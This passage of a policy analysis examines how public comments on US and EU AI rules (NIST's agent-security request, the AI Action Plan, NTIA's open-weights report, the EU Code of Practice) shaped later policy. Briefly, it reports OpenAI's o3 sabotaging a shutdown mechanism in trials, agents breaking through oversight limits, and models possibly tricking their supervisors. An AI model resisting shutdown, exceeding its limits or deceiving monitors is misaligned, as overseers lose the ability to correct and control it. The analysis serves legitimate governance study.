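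As evidence, Mallah cited tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. He argued that guidelines should treat such results "as a baseline, not a tail scenario". The trials show that a model can act this way, so the concern is not pure speculation. But Mallah is too quick to draw conclusions from them about how often agents do so in ordinary use, which the trials did not measure.

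Mallah asked for much more than Anthropic did. He wrote that people without a commercial interest in an agent should assess its risks, and that monitoring systems for higher-risk agents should be able to shut them down without waiting for a person. He also wanted deterministic controls to come before any AI supervisor. CrowdStrike and Perplexity wanted deterministic controls too, but their reason was that an attacker might trick the model, while Mallah's was that the model might trick its supervisor. A count of requested controls would miss this difference.

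The Future of Life Institute is missing from Wallsten and Oh Lam's list, so their review may underestimate how much commenters wrote about loss of control.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) came closest to the silence that the takeaways suggest. The first of its four main concerns was "rogue action", which covered unintended and harmful behavior. But the forum called prompt injection a "core driver" of this risk and never named misaligned objectives or specification gaming. It mentioned that agents can develop complex behavior that nobody programmed, and it asked for research on reliability. Anthropic and Microsoft, both members, raised harm by authorized agents in their own filings. The joint filing may have stayed closer to the common ground because it had to satisfy every member.

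The review covers four other organizations in much less detail. Wallsten and Oh Lam mention Google for its interest in benchmarks, CSET for its views on monitoring, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, for proposing a database of AI vulnerabilities. They record nothing about OpenAI except which questions it answered. These brief mentions don't show that the four ignored misaligned objectives, because the review gave only part of a parenthesis to the uncompromised agent even though Anthropic put it at the start of its filing.

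A few commenters didn't accept the scope NIST had set. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) called the security framing "dangerously incomplete", because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposed rules on who should get access to AI with advanced hacking abilities. NIST had excluded the misuse of agents for cyberattacks, so this proposal was barely within scope at best.

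### NIST's summary of the comments

In May 2026 NIST released a summary of the responses as NIST AI 800-5. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report three points on which commenters widely agreed:

- Agents present new security threats.
- Security concerns are a barrier to adoption.
- Basic cybersecurity principles still apply, but they need adapting for agents.

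The third point matches the Technology Policy Institute's main finding, and it is more credible because two separate readings reached it. The first two points are less informative because they were already in the notice. NIST had written that it was looking for "novel risks" and that security problems could hold back adoption. It asked which threats were unique to agents in question 1(a) and how far they discouraged use in 1(c). Someone who thought agents were ordinary software had little reason to comment.

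In the abstract, Riggs and colleagues list three roles that commenters identified for government: advising on how to put security measures in place, helping to share information, and promoting standards. Anthropic had asked for all three. The list includes nothing like the independent assessment that Mallah had demanded.

The abstract doesn't mention misaligned objectives either, but it doesn't name any particular threat, not even prompt injection, so the omission is weak evidence that NIST overlooked the subject. Looking for wide agreement is also likely to miss an argument that only a few commenters made, even a good one.

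### Guidance since May 2026

NIST has followed up on agent identity with two blog posts. Fisher (2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Many commenters had requested such follow-up, but NIST was already preparing a paper on agent identity before the docket closed. Anthropic welcomed that forthcoming paper in its March filing.

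The third risk reappeared more clearly in October in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring agents, shutting down undesired activity, strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, and notifying the government.

It also formally defines a "control incident" as, roughly, one or more agents taking significant actions that break through limits on their task or measures for human oversight, when neither the operator nor an attacker told them to. The agencies' definition covers much of the harm that Anthropic said NIST had no category for. An agent that works out salaries after its operator has barred it from the personnel system would probably qualify, if the result were serious enough. The deleted emails are a harder case, because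 the user did tell the agent to delete emails. An agent that grants refunds inconsistently, one of the Princeton researchers' examples, probably wouldn't qualify unless it also broke through a control.

The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, whereas Anthropic's examples came from everyday office work. The docket may also have had little influence on the guidance. In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into another company's systems, which gave officials an obvious reason to define such events. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes the ten practices as a response to "rogue" agents. Days earlier, federal agencies had also urged frontier developers to strengthen the closed environments in which they test models, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls,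 independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The independent testing they recommended is close to what Mallah had wanted, but this guidance is voluntary too.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which covered harm from "unintended actions" as well as attacks. It lists an update of SP 800-61, one of the documents that Anthropic criticized, among the areas for future work. NIST attributes the report to a directive in the 2025 AI Action Plan, so it had a reason to work on incidents before Anthropic wrote. A new version that no longer requires an incident to happen "without lawful authority" would match Anthropic's specific complaint much more closely than a general update would.

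## Comparing comments with the policies that followed

Researchers can look for signs of influence by comparing the comments in a docket with the document that officials published afterwards. This is a reasonable way to find uptake, and it is easy to do because both are usually public. Two such comparisons reached different conclusions. IAPP found that the White House had granted several of the main requests in the Action Plan docket, whereas Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, concluded that NTIA had not responded to the people who wrote to it about open-weight models.

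### The AI Action Plan and 755 organizations

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, a little over four months after comments closed. The 28-page plan covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House released it with three executive orders, which, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies. The orders deal with "woke AI" in government, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI.

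IAPP sorted the plan's recommendations into those that matched significant trends in the comments from about 755 organizations and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. It counted three broad requests as granted:

- **Education and training.** Carnegie Mellon University wanted schools to teach AI within other subjects, while Amazon and Google put more weight on retraining workers. The White House gave tasks in this area to the Education and Labor departments and the National Science Foundation.
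- **Data centers and electricity.** Commenters asked for a larger and more reliable power supply. The White House promised that, and faster permits too, partly by cutting environmental rules.
- **Cooperation between government and industry.** Many organizations praised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and some wanted to turn NIST into an independent regulator. The White House assigned NIST a great deal of work, though not as a regulator.

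The NIST result shows that a broad category can obscure a lot of detail. The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so an organization that had asked the government to keep the framework as it was got only part of what it asked for.

IAPP found three common requests missing from the plan: guidance on copyright, a national privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The request for guardrails is the closest to safety. Many organizations wanted rules that grew stricter with the risk, somewhat like the European Union's AI Act, and even some that favored faster development saw a need for guardrails. IAPP found only "slight nods in that direction" in the plan, such as support for research on how AI systems work.

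Nearly all of the roughly 9,000 individuals who commented wrote about copyright, which the plan does not mention. President Trump did address it in his speech announcing the plan, saying that enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation.

In its plan, the White House also added several things that few commenters had emphasized, including "woke AI." It told agencies with AI funding to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where the money goes, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to look at whether state rules interfere with its work. IAPP also put export controls, chip manufacturing and military AI in this group, because the White House went further on them than commenters had.

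IAPP does not explain how it coded the comments or how many organizations make a trend, so nobody can check its categories. Some are debatable. IAPP wrote that faster permits went beyond what commenters had suggested, but IFP had listed them among the typical requests. IFP had also found many requests for stronger export controls. IAPP's most reliable findings are probably the omissions it identified, since checking that a document lacks a privacy law is easier than deciding whether an idea in it is new.

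### Safety proposals in the plan

IAPP's themes are too broad to show what happened to particular safety proposals, so the table compares seven proposals from the filings with the plan. "Adopted" means the White House recommended roughly what commenters had asked for, and "softened" means it recommended a weaker version.

| Proposal | Who had asked | What the White House recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
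| National-security evaluations | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, IFP | CAISI evaluates frontier models together with their developers | Adopted, without a duty to take part |
| Interpretability research | Several organizations in IFP's evidence-of-risks topic | A program led by DARPA, the military research agency | Adopted |
| Biosecurity | Anthropic warned of the risk; OpenAI had urged better DNA screening in 2024 | Screening of DNA orders as a condition of federal research money | Adopted |
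| Sharing information on threats and incidents | Anthropic, CNAS, CSET | A center for sharing AI threat information, and updated plans for responding to incidents | Softened |
| Mandatory testing | Center for AI Policy; Anthropic, if evidence justified it | Nothing | Absent |
| Liability | Google and the Abundance Institute, for protection | No new liability law or safe harbor, but a review of past enforcement | Softened |
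| Preemption of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Pressure on states through federal funding | Softened |

The White House's plan for evaluations was close to what the large developers had all proposed. It wanted CAISI to lead tests of frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, with help from agencies with expertise in those fields. It also wanted CAISI to examine foreign models for backdoors and other weaknesses, and Anthropic had used DeepSeek's R1 to argue for something similar. Companies would take part as partners. The White House did not say what should happen if a model did badly, which was also the main gap in the companies' proposals.

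Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. The White House grouped it with research on controlling AI systems and on making them robust against attack. It justified this research by saying that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and other work where lives are at stake. Someone worried about loss of control would want much the same research, so the money may help with that problem anyway. But the White House adopted the proposal without the argument about loss of control, and a program with a military purpose might not study the questions most relevant to that risk.

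Biosecurity is the only safety proposal in the table that the White House backed with a real obligation. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to get synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers' identities, and the government would enforce this instead of accepting voluntary assurances. The obligation would fall on laboratories and, indirectly, on their suppliers, but not on AI developers, even though Anthropic's evidence concerned its own model's capabilities.

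Commenters who wanted better information about AI failures got a weaker version of what they asked for. Computer Weekly describes a potential center at the Department of Homeland Security for sharing and analyzing information about AI threats. The center resembles the channels between companies and intelligence agencies that Anthropic had requested. It is less like the national incident database that CNAS and CSET wanted, because it would deal mainly with security threats and would not require companies to report their failures.

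The White House did not ask Congress or any agency to make developers test their models. But its plan contained no legislative proposals, as IAPP notes, and a general duty to test would probably need a new law. The omission is therefore weak evidence that officials considered mandatory testing and rejected it. The plan's opening recommendations, which are about removing regulation, are a better sign of what officials would have thought of mandatory testing.

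Commenters who raised liability mostly wanted protection from it. They did not get a safe harbor, but the White House asked for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also wanted to change or cancel past orders that unduly burdened innovation, although IAPP notes that changing some of them would involve the courts.

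Overall, the government adopted proposals that asked it to do research, run tests or spend money, but not those that would have restricted AI developers. This fits the finding by Karakanta and colleagues that the plan mainly reflected private-sector concerns. But developers did not get the federal override of state law that they had asked for. Congress dropped a moratorium on state AI rules from its budget bill, after which the White House could offer only pressure on state budgets.

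### Aaronson's study of the open-weights docket

Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, studied how NTIA ran its 2024 consultation. She asked five questions:

1. When did the government consult people, and by what means?
2. What background material did it give them?
3. How hard did it try to reach people of all kinds?
4. Who responded?
5. Does anything show that officials used the responses?

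She then placed NTIA on a scale from the International Association for Public Participation, a professional body. The scale has five levels: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. At the lowest, the government only gives people information, and at the highest, it lets them decide.

After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 comments, slightly fewer than NTIA's 332. Individuals sent 241 of them (74%), 81 anonymously. She thought most respondents had a direct stake in the subject. NTIA had asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. She found little outreach beyond the official notice and speeches at two Washington policy organizations. She concluded that NTIA had informed and consulted the public but had done little to involve it.

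These criticisms of the process are mostly fair. An organization with policy staff can answer a list of 52 questions much more easily than a teacher or an artist can. Aaronson acknowledged that NTIA might have done outreach she could not see. She tried to ask the agency about this, but it canceled a discussion planned for October 2024.

Her answer to the fifth question is more doubtful. She wrote that NTIA "did not include any details about the public response in its final report", and elsewhere that the report "barely referred to the comments it received from the public". Her study focused more on the process than on the comments' content, so it was not well suited to finding arguments that NTIA took from them.

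### The comments in NTIA's endnotes

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) contradicts the first of those statements. Near the beginning, NTIA wrote that its findings were "based in large part on this feedback", meaning the comments and its other outreach. An agency can write that whether or not it is true, so the endnotes are better evidence. About 70 of the first 256 cite filed comments, often with a page number and a quotation.

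One endnote quotes 17 commenters who supported judging open models by their marginal risk, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the US Chamber of Commerce. Another collects views on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Unlearn.AI, for example, estimated six months to a year, a shorter lag than the Center for AI Policy estimated. NTIA also cited Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI there as doubting that anyone could give a reliable general figure. The note describes the disagreement fairly and includes the sort of detail Aaronson said was missing.

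NTIA also answered at least one comment in its main text. It repeated OpenAI's example of the state-backed hackers and inferred from their choice of closed models that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available. This doesn't refute OpenAI's point, which was that it could cut the hackers off.

A narrower version of Aaronson's criticism holds up. The main text refers to commenters only a few times, so someone who skipped the endnotes could easily agree with her. NTIA did not summarize the docket, say who had commented, or explain which of the main proposals it had rejected. It mostly cited organizations and a few named experts. Someone who sent a short anonymous comment would have found little sign that anyone had read it.

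The endnotes do not prove influence either. A citation shows that somebody at NTIA found a passage worth quoting, but staff can look for supporting quotations after they have made up their minds. Praise from commenters does not prove influence. New America's Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed the result on the day it came out. The institute was one of the 17 commenters in the note on marginal risk, but it would presumably have been just as pleased if NTIA had reached the same view without its letter.

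### What NTIA did with the safety arguments

NTIA considered three options: restrict open weights, monitor the risks and be ready to act, or accept and promote openness. It chose to monitor. It did not think the evidence justified restrictions at the time, but it declined to rule them out for future models.

In its report, NTIA accepted several of the safety commenters' premises, including that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights and that people can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. It also conceded that proof of a serious risk "might arise only after" a developer has released the dangerous model, which is the main difficulty with waiting for evidence. MIRI had used much the same reasoning to argue for keeping powerful models closed by default. NTIA instead proposed to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when a risk crossed one.

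An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would track how much expertise a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how hard it is to buy the materials. If someone with a master's degree could build one with legally unrestricted materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it still took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, the government could choose not to act. NTIA meant this only as an illustration, but it is more specific about when a government should act than most of the filings are. Its weakness is that it relies on tests detecting the danger in time, and NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

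Some of NTIA's recommendations were stronger than its headline conclusion suggests. It wanted the government to encourage audits of advanced closed models, and to require them where it had the authority, because those models give early warning of what open models will be able to do. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before developers release their weights, with the results made public where possible. OpenAI had proposed tests before release and MIRI had wanted even more caution, so "softened" fairly describes what happened to their requests.

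The closest match is a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The center did not want export controls on open models yet, but thought the biological risks were grave enough for the government to prepare such controls in case it needed them. NTIA quoted this passage in an endnote, and its overall recommendation was also to wait and prepare. The comment plausibly influenced that recommendation, although an agency facing uncertain evidence might well have reached it without anyone's advice.

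Loss of control got much less space. NTIA discussed it mainly in an endnote to a definition, where it called the danger "as-yet speculative" and said it would probably require abilities that known systems did not have. NTIA acknowledged that open models could make the problem worse, because people can remove their safeguards and give them more freedom to act, but said it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth". Elsewhere it mentioned the control of highly capable systems only in passing.

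MIRI had also conceded that the models of early 2024 probably posed no such risk, so it and NTIA agreed about the present. They disagreed about whether a danger from future systems justified a rule now, a question NTIA's endnote doesn't address. None of the 256 notes cites MIRI. NTIA did cite two other organizations concerned with catastrophic risk, the Center for AI Policy on the lag between open and closed models and the Future of Life Institute on degrees of openness. Neither citation concerns catastrophic risk, so a count of citations wouldn't show whether NTIA had considered their arguments about it.

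### Australia and Colombia

In a second study, *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared NTIA's consultation with one in Australia and one in Colombia. They used the same five questions and added two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", between "consult" and "involve" on the participation scale.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | Responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
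| Comment period | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Written responses | 326 | 510, of which the government published 447 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% | Academics, 58% |
| Government document | July 2024 | January 17, 2024 | February 12, 2024 |

Aaronson and Moreno judged that all three governments had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but that none had been responsive. That seems right for Colombia. Its science ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed. It kept the structure and content of the draft and did not indicate what had changed. The ministry told the researchers that it had analyzed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones. It may have done so, but six days is not long, and the ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders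 before it asked the public.

Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion that no government "really took the comments they received and changed policies" is harder to defend for Australia. The Australian government held 11 roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants, then published an interim response that linked people's concerns to planned measures. Submissions had asked for specialized oversight, and the government set up a temporary group of experts to advise on guardrails for AI. Aaronson and Moreno themselves describe this as a response to submissions, including those of Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.

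They may have had a higher standard in mind, such as a change in the law, and a temporary advisory group that operated until September 2024 is a modest result. But they don't say what a government would have to do to count as responsive. Their scale also puts Australia's published explanation on the same level as Colombia's bare assurance, although the difference between the two matters most to anyone interested in uptake.

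Their measure of participation isn't very informative either. They note that less than 1% of the population responded in each country, but a written consultation on AI will practically always fall short of 1%. In the United States, that would be more than three million people, and even the 10,068 comments in the Action Plan docket amount to about 0.003% of the population.

### Matches without influence

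A policy can match a comment perfectly without having been influenced by it, because officials may already have held the same view. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, more than two weeks before OSTP opened the Action Plan docket, so he already knew that AI companies wanted more electricity before they commented. Under President Biden, OSTP published a framework in April 2024 that tied federal research money to DNA screening. The AI Safety Institute already had testing agreements with developers when companies asked for more government testing. In all three cases, commenters were asking the government to continue or extend something it had already started.

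Commenters may also have echoed officials, for example on marginal risk. In its request for comment, NTIA (2024) had asked how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed ones, so respondents had a reason to answer in those terms. On March 21, 2024, six days before the deadline, NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had already learned the importance of "marginal or differential risks". Aaronson treats the speech as the only evidence she could find that NTIA considered the feedback, but anyone who heard it also learned which argument the agency liked. Databricks filed its comment on the day of the deadline, and NTIA later quoted the company's remarks on marginal risk as a sign of general agreement.

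Davidson's speech probably doesn't explain all 17 quotations. Researchers behind the Stanford letter had developed the idea in a paper that NTIA also cites directly, and both the agency and the commenters could have taken it from there. The dates don't show who learned it from whom.

Coincidental matches are also likely, because organizations made thousands of recommendations in the Action Plan docket and almost any AI policy would match some of them. The result depends, too, on how broadly the researcher words each recommendation. The same filing could be recorded as "test frontier models," which counts as adopted, or as "require developers to test frontier models," which counts as absent. A fairer comparison, which none of these studies made, would list what officials had said before the docket opened and count only the matches not already on that list.

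A change of government can affect policy more than any public comment. In 2024 NTIA chose to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them. A year later the White House recommended encouraging them, which is close to an option NTIA had rejected. Between the two decisions, Anthropic reported that a new model was getting better at supporting biological weapons work, which if anything was a reason for more caution. The obvious explanation for the shift is the change of administration.

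Cases in which officials seemed to be heading the other way offer more promising evidence that comments had an effect. In March 2025 the AI Safety Institute looked as though it might not survive, and Anthropic was among many commenters who asked the government to keep it or something like it. The Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in June, and in July the White House put it in charge of evaluating frontier models. The comments may well have helped, since officials had not obviously wanted this outcome at the start. But the companies that asked for it could also talk to officials directly, and comparing documents cannot separate the effect of their written comments from the effect of what they said in meetings.

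## Cases where a draft can be compared with its revision

When an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and then revises the text, readers can see which words changed after people objected. This doesn't prove that a comment caused a change, since an election or an order from a superior can happen between the two drafts.

NIST's guidance on misuse and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI were both released as drafts, received comments, and were then revised. The US Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal also received comments, but the administration changed before any revision.

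### Open models in NIST's misuse guidance

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) was the first draft of AI 800-1, NIST's voluntary guidance on misuse. NIST released it on July 26, 2024, and took comments until September 9. It released a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office.

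In the first draft, the institute advised developers to widen access to a model, including by releasing its weights, "only when misuse risks are adequately managed". Otherwise, it advised them to modify, delay or cancel the release. An appendix gave examples of safeguards, such as restricting who could use a model, withdrawing it after misuse and, as a last resort, not developing it.

Defenders of open models replied that they could not follow much of this advice. Ball (2024), in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, found nine of the draft's 14 example safeguards incompatible with open models, because a developer can't withdraw or monitor a file that strangers have downloaded. He thought a tenth safeguard seemed to discourage open release altogether. He also noted that one of the draft's seven objectives was to prevent theft of the model, which makes little sense if anyone may download it.

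Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, called the draft "inherently hostile" to open models and proposed separate guidance for open and closed ones. He wanted NIST to adopt the marginal-risk test that NTIA had just endorsed.

Jung overstated his case. He wrote that NIST mentioned weighing benefits only in a footnote on the last page, but the main text told developers to "weigh potential benefits against the misuse risks" when they set risk thresholds. It also told them to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the other resources available to the attacker, which is a marginal-risk comparison, though the text didn't call it that. He was right, though, that the advice on releasing a model considered only the risks.

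The institute made several changes in the second draft that answered these complaints:

- It limited the guidance to the "additional or novel misuse risk" that a model introduces.
- It added "if necessary" to the objective on theft, which it now called unauthorized access.
- It removed canceling a release from the main advice, leaving modification or delay.
- It suggested releasing a model in stages, first through the developer's own servers and later as downloadable weights.
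- It advised developers of open models to collect reports of misuse and to work with hosting platforms against versions that people had altered to do harm.
- It replaced "not develop the model at all" with delaying development.

These changes made the advice much easier for an open developer to follow, but they did not endorse every open release. The institute kept its warning that a developer can do little to reverse a release of weights, which was also the main premise of those who wanted restrictions. It still asked developers to document that the risks of a release were within their own tolerance. It did not adopt Jung's proposal to split the guidance in two.

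### Responsibility along the supply chain

The first draft dealt mainly with a model's initial developer. The institute acknowledged that other parties had important roles but said they were "not the focus of this document".

The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, objected that developers might have to "micromanage" what others did with their models. It compared summarizing a restaurant's lunch options with summarizing potential threats from a terrorist organization. The technical task is the same, but the risks are different, and a developer can't foresee every use. SIIA, a software industry association, also thought the draft neglected the rest of the supply chain.

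In the second draft, the institute added a section on eight groups, including cloud providers, hosting platforms, app stores, outside evaluators, government agencies and the public. A hosting platform, for instance, could ban harmful uses in its terms of service and look for violations. Developers remained the main audience, so the new section mostly added responsibilities for others rather than reducing those of developers.

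Mozilla (2024), the organization behind Firefox, provides the most precise match between a comment and a change. It asked NIST to mention open-source repositories in its definition of "distribution channel", and the second draft added "access to the full model on open-source repositories" to that definition. Somebody else may have made the same request, but a new phrase in the exact place Mozilla named is a much better sign of influence than a general idea that many people were discussing, such as marginal risk.

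NIST was less receptive to Mozilla's larger requests. Mozilla wanted it to define open-source models and to describe "gradients of access", a scale from chatting with a model to downloading it, and the risks at each step. NIST did neither. Mozilla also asked for tiered requirements for small developers, and NIST added a sentence to say that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources.

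### Risk thresholds and outside scrutiny

The institute also revised its advice on deciding how much risk is too much. In the first draft, it advised developers to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat, such as help with a biological weapon.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment with the same title as NIST's draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues advised against deciding whether to release a model by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. The five researchers, all affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wanted NIST to allow for capability thresholds too. A developer might decide, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs a specified set of safeguards. Testers can check for that ability more easily than they can estimate the probability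 of an epidemic.

The second draft moved in this direction. The institute dropped the advice to set a risk threshold for each threat and told developers to match the capabilities they expected with suitable safeguards. But the draft's planning advice did not tell them to fix a limit in advance, and mentioned an organization's risk tolerance only as something to consider. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked NIST to recommend that companies decide which risks are unacceptable before they measure them. This is sensible because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can set it just above the risk it measured.

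Schuett and colleagues had more success on some smaller points. They suggested adding physical security to the advice on protecting models, and the institute did. They also wanted developers to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute did not add safety cases as a practice, but it did ask developers to record why their planned safeguards were adequate.

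Two less conspicuous changes reduced the role of outsiders:

- **Red teams.** These are testers who try to get around a model's safeguards. In the first draft, developers were to rely on outside experts who were "meaningfully independent from the model developer". In the second, independence became one of several factors to consider, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives.
- **Accountability.** In the first draft, developers were to share information about their risk management with independent recipients who could hold them to account, for example by publicizing their failings. In the second, they were to share it with other developers and businesses in the supply chain, and the advice about independent recipients was gone.

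Neither Ball nor Jung had asked for these changes, which have no obvious connection with open models. The changes matter because a company's own testers may have reasons to rate its model favorably.

The institute strengthened other parts of the guidance. It added a detailed appendix on how to measure dangerous capabilities and two more on chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It also extended its advice on reporting problems, which had covered employees and contractors, to the general public.

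### NIST's explanation

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. It lists open models, marginal risk and the supply chain among the main updates. The AI Alliance later said NIST had "adopted many of our recommendations". NIST's list does not mention the new treatment of thresholds, red teams or independent recipients.

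In its *Federal Register* notice, NIST attributed changes to the earlier round of comments but mentioned the chemical, biological and cyber appendices separately. A presidential memorandum from October 2024 may explain those appendices more than the comments do. It directed the institute to issue guidance on testing and managing the risks of these models, and the second draft cites it.

Even the emphasis on marginal risk may have a source other than the comments. NTIA published its report on open weights four days after NIST's first draft. Both agencies belong to the Commerce Department, so officials had good reason to make the two documents consistent whether or not anyone complained. Still, Jung and the AI Alliance both quoted NTIA's report in their letters to NIST, which made the inconsistency hard to overlook.

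The Center for AI Policy also asked for a companion document on misalignment and loss of control, because both drafts covered only deliberate misuse. NIST was still citing the second draft a year later, so its concessions to commenters had not yet become final guidance.

### Systemic risks in the European Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models that could cause harm on a large scale. The voluntary Code of Practice describes how their developers can comply. According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write it and let about 1,000 participants give feedback. Freshfields' *The Final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text to July 10, 2025.

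The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cautions that including a suggestion at that stage "does not guarantee its inclusion in the final Code". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that feedback led to "substantial changes". Both civil rights groups and the companies the Code would cover gave feedback, so this general acknowledgment doesn't show whose objections led to the changes.

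The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; the use of AI to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, companies had to assess only four: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination had moved to a list of other risks that a company could consider.

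Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected in March 2025 to making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Civil society groups made similar complaints. The drafters then partly reversed the change. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice*, reports that a June version broadened the risk categories to include fundamental rights and democratic processes.

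In the final text, companies must assess the same four risks for every model with systemic risk. They must also look for other systemic risks, and consider harm to fundamental rights and to society when they do. So they can't ignore discrimination, but they can conclude that a model poses no systemic risk of that kind. The lawmakers' letter is a plausible reason for this partial reversal, though lawmakers had more power over the Commission than an ordinary commenter has.

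Loss of control, by contrast, was on the list in both the first draft and the final version. European drafters named a risk that American companies and officials mostly left out of their documents on the AI Action Plan.

### Outside evaluators in the European Code

The first draft called for independent experts to test models before release. Under the third draft, a company would get an outside assessment before putting a model on the market unless it could show the model was sufficiently safe. Bertuzzi reports that the June version kept outside evaluators and set conditions for using internal teams instead.

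According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the final text exempts a company from using outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the Code, or if it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

The exemption for similar models is reasonable for a minor update, since repeating every test would cost a lot and show little. It would be riskier for a model with new abilities that the usual tests don't measure, because the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. The other exemption could apply often in fields such as biological weapons, where few people have the necessary expertise. Even with these exemptions, the Code supports outside evaluation more strongly than NIST's second draft does, because a company has to justify doing without outside evaluators, whereas NIST treats independence as one factor in choosing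 a red team.

### Industry access to the European drafters

Companies had lobbied hard for a weaker Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU. The third draft, with its shorter list of compulsory risks, came out soon afterwards. The timing is consistent with successful lobbying, but Meta's general complaint doesn't show that Meta asked for the change on discrimination.

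Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, carried out its investigation with another campaign group, LobbyControl. Euronews reports that the groups used interviews and lobby papers, and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules.

The conclusion about access is the better supported of the two. The European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* announced workshops for model providers in January 2025, in addition to the working groups open to other participants. The workshops made practical sense, because providers would have to carry out the tests and knew what was feasible. But the workshops also gave them an extra chance to argue against rules they disliked. To show that this access weakened a particular rule, the investigators would need to connect a company's request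 to a change in the text and rule out other reasons for the change.

Complaints continued as the final text approached. In the opinion article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end. The two campaign groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting, according to Kroet (2025) in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

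Governments also applied pressure. Euronews reports that the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. If a company's comment and its government's letter ask for the same change and the drafters make it, readers can't tell from the published drafts which was decisive. Pressure from companies and Washington clearly had limits, though, since outside evaluation was controversial and survived in the final text.

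### The American reporting proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have placed binding duties on developers training a model with more than 10^26 calculations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and on owners of very large computing clusters. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) explains that they would have to report to the Bureau every quarter and answer its follow-up questions.

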